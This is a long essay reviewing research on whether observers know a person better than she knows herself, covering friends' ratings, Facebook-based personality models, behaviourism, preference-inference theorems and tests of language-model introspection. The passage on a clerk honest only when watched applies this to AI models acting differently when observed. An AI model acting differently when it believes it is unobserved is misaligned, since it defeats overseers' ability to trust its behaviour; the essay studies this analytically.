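Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An other perspective on personality*, combined studies of 44,178 people in 263 samples and found that observers' ratings of personality predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did. Observers who saw a lot of someone were somewhat more accurate, but large gains in accuracy required intimacy. The job result calls for some caution because supervisors usually judge job performance. A worker who seems conscientious to her colleagues will probably seem so to her supervisor, whether or not she gets more done.

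Relationships are a better test, since a break-up is an objective outcome. In 1999 Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' current relationships would last. The students were more confident and more optimistic than the others, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate. But the researchers also asked everyone how good the relationship was, and the students' answers were better than the others' at predicting whether the couple would stay together.

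So the students knew more about their relationships but made worse forecasts. They seem to have focused on their relationships' strengths and paid little attention to how often student romances end. A roommate would have forecast best by asking the student how things were going and ignoring the student's own prediction.

Observers' ratings can also predict illness and death. Vazire and Mehl describe a study of heart-failure patients in which a spouse's confidence that the patient could manage the illness predicted survival over four years, even after the researchers allowed for the patient's own confidence. Some spouses may have noticed, for example, that the patient was skipping pills. But confident spouses may also have given better care, in which case their ratings predicted survival partly because of that care.

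The longest study began in the 1930s, when 600 people in their mid-twenties rated their own personalities and several friends of each participant rated them too. In 2015 Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared these ratings with how long the participants had lived. Men whose friends rated them as conscientious and open to new experiences tended to live longer, as did women whose friends rated them as agreeable and emotionally stable. Friends' ratings predicted lifespan better than self-ratings did.

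Jackson and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to the number of friends. Each friend makes mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. If *r* is the correlation between two friends' ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* friends:

reliability = (*k* × *r*) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In Vazire and Mehl's study, *r* was 0.32, so one friend's rating has a reliability of 0.32 and the average of five has 1.6 / 2.28, or 0.70. Correlations with an outcome rise with the square root of reliability, here by a factor of about 1.5. If one friend's rating correlated 0.20 with lifespan, the average of five would correlate about 0.30, although none of the five knew the person any better. The formula assumes that the friends make their mistakes independently, but friends who gossip with each other may share mistakes. Still, a fair comparison would set a person's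 self-rating against one friend's rating at a time, because each person has only one self to ask.

### Machines as observers

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a computer model to estimate the personalities of 86,220 Facebook users from the pages they had "liked". The model estimated their scores on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Its estimates correlated 0.56 on average with users' own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. With ten likes the model did better than a work colleague, but it needed about 300 to match a spouse.

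The friends had filled in a much shorter questionnaire than the users, which put them at some disadvantage. More importantly, the researchers measured accuracy against the users' opinions of themselves, as in Ickes's tests of how well people read each other. They partly avoided this problem by also predicting outcomes such as drug use and physical health. The computer predicted some of these better than the users' self-ratings did.

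The 2015 program had to be trained on thousands of people's likes and answers. Language models can rate someone from her words without such training, but with mixed results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored people from their Facebook posts, and the scores correlated 0.29 to 0.33 with self-ratings. Zhu (2025) tested four newer models on 555 interviews. DeepSeek's estimates of conscientiousness correlated 0.15 with self-ratings, though the self-ratings came from a questionnaire with only two questions per trait. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores from untuned models agreed least with self-ratings, and that agreement rose as researchers customised the models for the task.

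Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had better results with richer material in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They used short daily video diaries from one group and recordings of another group saying whatever came into their heads. Seven commercial models read the transcripts and filled in a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. The models' scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best, as one would expect. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health.

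The University of Michigan's press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* announced that AI may understand people even better than their close family and friends do. It also says that the study did not test the models against judgements by friends or family. Wright and colleagues instead compared the models with the levels of agreement found in earlier studies, which used other people and other materials, and had no matched observer read the same diaries.

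The recordings of spontaneous thoughts come fairly close to the imagined case in which Omar receives Nadia's inner speech. A model that reads them has evidence that friends normally lack, so if it does better than friends, the extra evidence may be the only reason. The study also can't show whether a model with that evidence would know the speaker as well as she knows herself, because it again used her self-rating as the right answer.

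### Predicting without reading a mind

Knowing some of a person's traits just means being able to predict their behaviour. Being talkative is just talking a lot, so a friend who correctly predicts how much a man will talk knows how talkative he is. Vazire's remark that "personality is not who you think you are; it's who you are" is most convincing about traits like this. Anxiety is different because it partly consists of how someone feels. Vazire and Mehl accept that counting what people do leaves out what it is like to be them.

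A forecast can also be accurate without using any information about the individual. In 2000 Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. 83% said they would, but they expected only 56% of their fellow students to buy one. When the sale took place, 43% did. The students were much better at predicting their peers, whose minds they mostly knew nothing about, because they relied on what people generally do. If they had applied the same figure to themselves, they would have made better forecasts without learning anything new about their own generosity.

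Base rates of this kind can't explain all of the results with friends. If friends gave every student the same rating, the ratings would not correlate with behaviour, so Vazire and Mehl's observers must have known something about the particular student. But they may have known only the student's habits. A flatmate who knows that a man watches television every evening can safely predict that he will watch it tonight, without having a view on whether he enjoys it, is lonely, or wants to avoid a phone call from his brother.

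A questionnaire based on astrology shows that a successful prediction may be weak evidence of what lies behind it. 冯 (2026) reported in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应*, a Chinese news story, that Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on an astrology textbook. Six hundred people answered both, along with a Big Five questionnaire.

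The traits that astrologers assign to "fire" signs did not correlate in real people, so a high "fire" score doesn't measure any single trait. Yet the astrological questionnaire predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five did. Presumably some of its statements touched on mood, and those were enough. GPT-4 also predicted the average answer to each question before anyone had taken the questionnaires, but this general knowledge of people would not help it identify which of the 600 were depressed.

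Prediction is better evidence of insight when habit gives no guidance and different states of mind would lead to different behaviour. Suppose two colleagues never come to office parties, one because she is afraid of strangers and the other because he is bored by small talk. An observer can predict that both will miss the next party just by knowing that they missed the others. If the office invites them to a lecture where nobody has to speak to anyone, he may well come for the subject, and she may come too because she can sit at the back. If it invites them to debate that subject with a visiting team, he may eagerly accept while she stays at home. An observer who predicted both results would seem to know something about why they avoid parties. The studies of friends, spouses and language models did not set tasks of this kind, so they do not show how much of the observers' success came from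 understanding the person.

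## How much can conduct alone reveal?

People act on beliefs and desires together, and different pairs can lead to the same act. A man who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Somebody who sees only the umbrella can't tell which, but an observer who knows he hates getting wet can infer that he expects rain, and one who knows he has just read a sunny forecast can infer that he wants shade.

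Watching someone for longer helps to show what he thinks. If a man carrying an umbrella opens it when the sun comes out, he probably wanted shade, though he might be hiding from someone across the street. Locke and Ryle trusted a long and varied record of conduct to reveal what a person thinks, and such a record does rule out many combinations of belief and desire. Some philosophers went further and held that a mental state is nothing more than actual and possible conduct.

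### People who never show pain

Logical behaviourism, which philosophers in Vienna proposed around 1930, implies that a complete account of how people behave and would behave leaves out nothing about their minds. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Putnam argues against both this view and a weaker one, on which the meaning of "pain" guarantees only that people in pain *normally* wince, groan or complain.

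Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but after they discovered the virus that causes it, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. On Putnam's account, "polio" had always meant whatever normally caused the symptoms. Similarly, pain is what normally causes wincing and groaning, so it doesn't consist of these effects.

Putnam argues that pain could occur without the behaviour that usually expresses it. He imagines "super-spartans", who for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, though they admit to agony in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years even newborn children share their parents' views. He then removes verbal reports too, by imagining "X-worlders" who pretend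 not to know what pain is. One of them may still think to himself that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that this would disgrace his family.

If this story makes sense, no statement about behaviour follows from "he is in pain" alone. Pain makes people wince only if they have no stronger reason to keep still, just as expecting rain makes them carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. This counts strongly against *defining* pain by behaviour, but it doesn't show that conduct is poor evidence of pain in ordinary people, who do wince.

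*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that most behaviourists have claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. A super-spartan meets this condition, since he would presumably scream if he gave up his ideology. But then his pain shows only in what he would do if his beliefs were different, and behaviourists wanted to explain beliefs by behaviour too. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy objects to a similar story that a total pretence would be a way of life rather than a pretence. But the X-worlders' pretence isn't total, because they still complain in their thoughts.

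Putnam thinks the X-worlders' pain could still be detected. Scientists might discover waves from human brains that they could decode into people's unspoken thoughts. If they decoded waves from X-worlders' brains in the same way and found complaints of pain, the best explanation would be that X-worlders feel pain. The scientists would have learned this without relying on the X-worlders' outward conduct, though they would first have needed to check the decoder against what other people were thinking.

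### Tea, coffee and habit

Even if conduct doesn't define what someone wants, an observer with a full enough record of it might be able to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a limit on this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, and suppose that such a program already has the best possible behavioural evidence, a complete account of what a person would do in every situation.

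They divide the person into two parts. Her reward function gives each possible action a number for how much she wants it. Her planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. The program has to work out both parts from the actions alone. Take an agent that always chooses tea over coffee:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
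| Likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the higher value |
| Likes coffee and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lower value |
| Has no preference and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the values |

All three explanations predict tea every time, so observing more cups cannot show which is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that the problem is general. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour given those wants, because a planner can ignore the wants.

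Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express an explanation. Turning "likes tea and chooses well" into "likes coffee and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, however complicated the agent is. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

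For a real person, the explanation most of us would accept is probably *more* complicated than these. It has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes, so it must specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a shopper would have to include differences like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, and they have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation was the shortest.

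When a woman orders tea every day, people assume she likes tea, though a coffee lover who always chose badly would order the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson's listener needs a similar presumption to interpret a speaker's words. Evolution doesn't seem to justify such assumptions, because natural selection acts on behaviour. An animal that wanted to starve and always failed would eat as well as one that wanted to live, so being bad at getting what it wanted wouldn't kill it. The theorem shows that ordinary judgements about other people rest on more than conduct, but it doesn't make them unreasonable.

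Armstrong and Mindermann also describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. The theorem still holds, because the observer has to assume that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants.

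### A hundred watched tasks

Suppose a manager wonders whether a new clerk is honest by conviction or honest only when somebody is watching. Before she has seen him work, she thinks conviction is four times as likely, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Each thing she sees him do changes the odds by the same rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this behaviour if he is honest by conviction ÷ chance of it if he is honest only when watched)

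She watches him handle cash a hundred times, and the till is right every time. Either kind of clerk would get the till right 99% of the time when watched, so each task multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, and after a hundred tasks they are still 4 to 1.

The record is still useful. The manager may also have feared that the clerk was a reckless thief, whose till would be right only 90% of the time even when she was watching. Each correct till multiplies the odds against this by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and a hundred multiply them by nearly 14,000. She can now predict very well what he will do while she watches.

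Then a customer overpays when the clerk thinks he is alone. Suppose a clerk with convictions would return the money 95% of the time, and an opportunist 20%. If he returns it, the odds that he has convictions rise to 19 to 1. If he keeps it, they fall to 1 to 4, because an opportunist is sixteen times as likely to keep it. Either way, she has learned more about his convictions from one overpayment than from the hundred watched tasks.

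The test works only if the clerk believes he is alone. An opportunist who suspects a hidden camera half the time would return the money in about 60% of cases, so seeing the clerk return it would raise the odds that he is honest only to about 6 to 1. To learn what he wants, the manager has to know what he believes, as with the man and his umbrella. Researchers can easily create revealing situations for a language model by editing its prompt, while the manager may have to wait years for one.

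### What an observer can recover

An observer who makes some assumptions about an agent can learn a good deal more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between an agent's goal, its behaviour and its model of the world, meaning whatever lets it predict the results of its actions. Planning works out the behaviour from the goal and the model. Researchers who want to know an agent's goal usually infer it from the behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues instead recover the model from the behaviour and the goal.

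An observer can offer the agent two ways of succeeding and see which it chooses. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticking door ten times. It succeeds if it first presses the left button and the door then opens at most six times, or if it first presses the right button and the door then opens more than six times. It presses the right button. When the threshold is raised from six to seven, it presses the left button. If the robot is making the best choice each time, the door must open on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. The observer can learn this without opening up the robot or touching the door.

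Richens and colleagues prove that this works for any sufficiently capable agent. Let *P* be the true chance that an action has a certain result, and *n* the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle. Let *δ* measure how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so that *δ* = 0.5 means it succeeds at least half as often. The observer can then recover *P* with an error of at most

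√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the error for 51 steps is at most 0.14.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent at goals with several steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model of its world, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its behaviour. They tested their method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. On average, it recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*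 (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything.

The recovered model describes the real world, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. But an observer who assumes that the agent's choices would be nearly optimal *if its own beliefs were true* can use the same method to recover what the agent believes about the world, even where those beliefs are false. So conduct can reveal beliefs in detail to an observer who, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's, knows the agent's goal and can assume that the agent pursues it competently.

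An observer may still be unable to predict the agent when the world changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned correctly how often patients recover on each. Its developers would now like to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them the same improved blood pressure. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit the original data equally well:

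| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among the original patients | 40% | 60% |
| Recovery with the second drug, on account 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with the second drug, on account 2 | 80% | 40% |

The AI's decisions so far fit both accounts, but it will go on prescribing B if it has learned account 1 and switch to A if it has learned account 2.

Only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. All of these would recover on B but only half on A, which contributes 20 percentage points to B's overall lead. The other 60% never had that blood pressure, so nobody knows how they would respond. B might cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. The AI may therefore believe that B's overall lead is anything from −40 to +80 points. Without any data, the range would have been −100 to +100, so the developers have learned something, but not which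 treatment the AI will choose. If only 10% of patients had lacked the relevant blood pressure, a 20-point lead for B among the rest would have ruled out A.

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for a wide class of changes. These bounds tighten if the AI has also mastered other environments. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision it might make, however much of its past behaviour they have seen.

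The calculation assumes that the AI acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, is right about what its decisions did in the original setting, and chooses whatever it expects to work best. It also assumes that observers can measure what the AI is trying to achieve. When Bellot and colleagues allow for small errors in the AI's beliefs, the range widens to between −55 and +88 points. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and observers don't know how this relates to actual recovery, the range is again −100 to +100.

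Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even if all the assumptions hold. On one definition, an AI considers its decision about a patient fair if it believes the result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Nobody ever sees the same patient in both groups. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can neither rule out nor establish that the AI believes it is being fair. Harm is slightly easier, since observers can sometimes narrow down how much harm the AI thinks a decision does compared with an alternative.

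These limits are consistent with the theorem about world models, because an agent can know what usually follows its actions without knowing what causes what. Someone who has watched two dials always move together can predict them perfectly but not know what will happen when somebody holds one in place.

### Faces and lies

A wife who sees her husband scowl over the dishes has much less evidence than these idealised observers. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined whether people can infer emotions from faces. By their criteria, as the Association for Psychological Science describes them, a scowl reveals anger only if people reliably scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl when they aren't. The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 findings, and Barrett estimates that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry (University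 of Wisconsin–Madison, 2019). People also scowl when they are concentrating.

Suppose a man is angry on one evening in ten, and scowls on 25% of his angry evenings and 5% of the others. Seeing him scowl raises the chance that he is angry from 10% to 36%. Seeing no scowl lowers it only to 8%, so the absence of a scowl is weak evidence that he isn't angry. If he scowls while scrubbing a burnt pan equally often whether or not he is angry, a scowl over the pan is no evidence of anger.

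Researchers disagree about how strongly emotions are linked to facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of six emotions and found that people seldom made the complete expression that theory predicts, with an average effect size of 0.13. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that their data show a larger association than most found in personality and social psychology. Both may be right, because an association that is large by that standard can still be too weak to make it easy to tell what someone feels from a single expression.

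Strong feelings are easier to see. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of tennis matches, each extra point of felt intensity after winning a rally nearly doubled the odds that two coders would both see a positive expression. The situation matters too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that actors were moderately consistent only when portraying fear, happiness and surprise, and that viewers judged the photographs differently when they also read the scene the actor was playing. Schwitzgebel's wife knew the situation and had years of experience with his face, so she may have done much better than a stranger with a photograph.

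Lies allow a cleaner test than emotions, because experimenters can tell people when to lie and so know the right answer. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. When they called something a lie, they were right about 56% of the time. They were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

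The typical judge in these studies saw and heard a stranger for less than a minute. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and the speaker already knew each other, so their figures don't apply to Omar, who has watched Nadia try to quit smoking four times. Expertise doesn't seem to help with strangers. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that in a later analysis by the same researchers, most people's scores were close to 54%, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

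*Why do lie-catchers fail?* found that judges do badly mainly because liars behave much like people telling the truth, and that judges rarely rely on the wrong signs. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, even an observer who combined the known signs could not expect to be right more than 70% of the time. Like the manager watching the till, judges won't gain much from paying closer attention if liars and honest people behave almost alike.

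*I Told You So!* notes that liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more than truthful people do, and that these differences are better signs of lying than nervous movements.

### Words as conduct

One could reply that conduct reveals more than most of these cases suggest, because speaking is also conduct. The man with the umbrella can say aloud, "It's for the sun." The super-spartans say when they are in pain, and only the X-worlders keep it entirely to themselves.

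Self-reports add a great deal to what conduct reveals. Without one, an observer who sees a man carrying an umbrella has to wait for the weather to change to learn whether it's for sun or rain. Suppose the observer thinks the two reasons equally likely, and that the man would say "It's for the sun" 95% of the time if that were true and 5% if it weren't. If he says it, the odds that the umbrella is for the sun rise from even to 19 to 1. He can also say what he would do in situations that have never arisen.

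The clerk's words are much weaker evidence. He would say "I would never steal" whether he had convictions or was an opportunist, so hearing it hardly changes the odds of either. The manager would learn more from an answer that one kind of clerk is more likely to give than the other, such as an admission that he had once kept an overpayment.

Counting words as conduct doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either. A coffee lover whose poor judgement leads her to order tea every day might also say "I like tea" whenever anyone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A listener therefore has to assume that the speaker is trying to tell the truth and is able to. The speaker's past honesty is evidence that she is trying to, but honest people may still be wrong about their own reasons,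 such as why they chose a particular pair of stockings.

Agents and observers also still differ in what they know. If Bem's man knows only from his own trips that he likes Thai food, a neighbour who has counted those trips learns nothing more when he says so. But the people who chose between rental homes in Morris and colleagues' study knew more than observers could tell from their choices, so observers would have learned something by asking them.

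## Does a language model know itself better than an observer does?

An observer who has read a hundred of a person's choices still lacks her memories and her private theories about herself. Experimenters can match a language model and its observer more closely by using a second model as the observer and training both on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it has probably used something that isn't in the record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for this privileged access "mixed".

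### Two models and one record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on several pairs of models. For Llama 70B, a model from Meta, it went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers recorded how Llama responded to many short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence or a list of animals to continue.
2. They trained Llama to answer questions about its responses without writing the responses out. What would the second letter be? Would it choose the option that makes more money?
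3. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, to answer the same questions about Llama.
4. They asked both models about Llama's responses to kinds of prompt that neither had met in training.

They also swapped the roles. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| | Llama predicts | GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's responses | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o's responses | 36.6 | 49.4 |

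Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. Before this training, though, the models predicted themselves hardly better than someone who always guesses the most common response. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point even after training.

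The training covered only the most likely response to each prompt, but the models' predictions also reflected less likely ones. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second letter of its response 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training on its own responses cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's responses cut it only to 21.3.

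Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. Where its responses had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own responses matched the new response 35% of the time and the old one 22% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new responses.

### Answering by doing

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use "self-simulation". For example, a model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" internally and then answer "u".

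This resembles Byrne's step from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining", which gives a true conclusion even when it isn't raining. A model that goes from "the next word is Fuji" to "I would write Fuji" will be right even if another mountain fits the sentence better. The same step is much less reliable when GPT-4o uses it to predict what Llama would write, because GPT-4o's next word may be "Everest" when Llama's is "Fuji".

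Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. A model can probably compute one word internally, but not a whole film review. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether a review they wrote would be favourable, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. The training also did not consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

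The observer did just as well as the model itself on one practical question. Binder and colleagues had Llama and an observer, GPT-4o, predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

A model that predicts itself better than another model does may still not be introspecting. A woman can often guess what her twin will order in a café by deciding what she would order herself. She would do worse with a stranger, but she can't see into her twin's mind. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, warn that differences between two models can likewise look like introspection. They tested whether models' judgements about language matched the probabilities those models assign to sentences. According to *Identifying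 Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained a model's apparent advantage in judging itself.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find a self-knowledge advantage in a test using hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They then trained models to predict whether Qwen would change its answer without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The researchers could check these counterfactual predictions by deleting the hint.

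A copy of Qwen trained on such cases was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Llama model of similar size with the same training. Without this training, Qwen was right only 9% of the time. It hardly ever predicted a change, although the hint caused one in about half the cases. People who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice made much the same mistake.

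Li and colleagues also altered Qwen's activations directly. For example, while Qwen processed "Paris is the capital of", they could swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether its answer changed from France to Italy. The trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact result 64% of the time, and Llama did so 54% of the time.

It isn't clear why hints gave Qwen, but not Llama 70B, an advantage over its observer. One possible reason is that Binder and colleagues' observer was much more capable than Llama, while Li and colleagues' was about as capable as Qwen. A strong observer may make up for what it can't see. Later tests of explanations have also had conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for the model, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none.

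Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, took a different approach, relying on how training changes a model's behaviour. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without a hint, then trained it to give explanations that were correct for those answers. During this training they penalised changes in its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway. Suppose Qwen used to answer A with the hint and B without it, and now answers B either way. The explanation it learned ("my answer would change") is now false, but a model that merely repeated the explanations it was trained on would still give it.

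When the old explanation and Qwen's new behaviour disagreed, Qwen's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for whether Qwen judged people more kindly if they told their stories in the first person, and 63% for whether the user's stated role affected its refusals. Qwen's explanations became less accurate when Guo and colleagues used explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen only about half the time, but they still fitted Qwen's behaviour better than they fitted Llama's.

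When Guo and colleagues altered activations at various points in Qwen's network, the effects on its answers and on its explanations were closely correlated (0.89). The model seems to use much of the same machinery to answer a question and to explain how a hint affects the answer. Without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

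This makes it unlikely that Qwen was only repeating facts about itself from its training, since those facts were wrong in the training data. But it isn't quite a comparison between a model and a matched observer, because no other model learned from a record of Qwen's new behaviour.

### Macbeth buys a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted experiments like the one with rental homes to language models. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. They gave each character random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

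The models learned to choose much as the characters did. In separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at any choices, the researchers asked them to imagine being Macbeth and say how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These are the correlations between the weights they reported and the weights that fitted their choices:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
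| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the untrained models' reports with the weights the trained models later used. It shows that common sense about flats did not help predict those weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about choices for which the models had no special training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

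The experiment shows that models can describe what drives their choices, but not that they do it better than an observer. Plunkett and colleagues worked out the models' weights from a list of choices, so an outsider can do the same. The researchers didn't have another model guess the weights from those choices.

They also don't claim that the models introspected. The training that taught GPT-4o to pick flats with low ceilings may also have taught it to say that low ceilings matter, so that it didn't need to examine anything when asked. And since GPT-4o was playing Macbeth, it may have been describing Macbeth much as it would describe any other character.

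### Guessing the temperature

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a next word other than the most likely one. Raising it makes the text stranger and less predictable. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection, because the temperature had helped to cause the report.

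Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too generous. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can say correctly that she has a fever, and the fever helped cause her answer, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore define a model as introspecting if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

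Researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always said their temperature was high after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and low after being asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The researchers then showed each sentence and its prompt to all four models. The model that had written the sentence judged the temperature no better than the others did, and none did better than chance.

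However, this test is hard for the models because the software that runs a model applies the temperature *after* the network has computed how likely each word is. The setting therefore affects the network's activations only through the words already chosen. A model could still notice that its sentence contained words it had rated as unlikely, which another model would be less able to check, but these models showed no sign of doing so. Their failure gives little evidence about states that affect the activations directly.

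The definition also depends on what the third party may do. Song and colleagues let it prompt the model, so a third party could have Llama finish the sentence about the mountain and then look at the second letter. Binder and colleagues admit that this would be simpler than asking Llama for a prediction. Song and colleagues nevertheless accept Binder and colleagues' experiment as evidence of privileged access.

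### Adding a concept to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models could detect a pattern added to their activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations when the prompt was "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for many other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern while the model was replying, and asked whether it detected anything.

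A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that had already written about dust, for example, could have inferred from its own text that the concept had been injected, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported one. The injections also didn't lead Opus to agree with unrelated false statements, so they weren't simply making it more likely to say yes.

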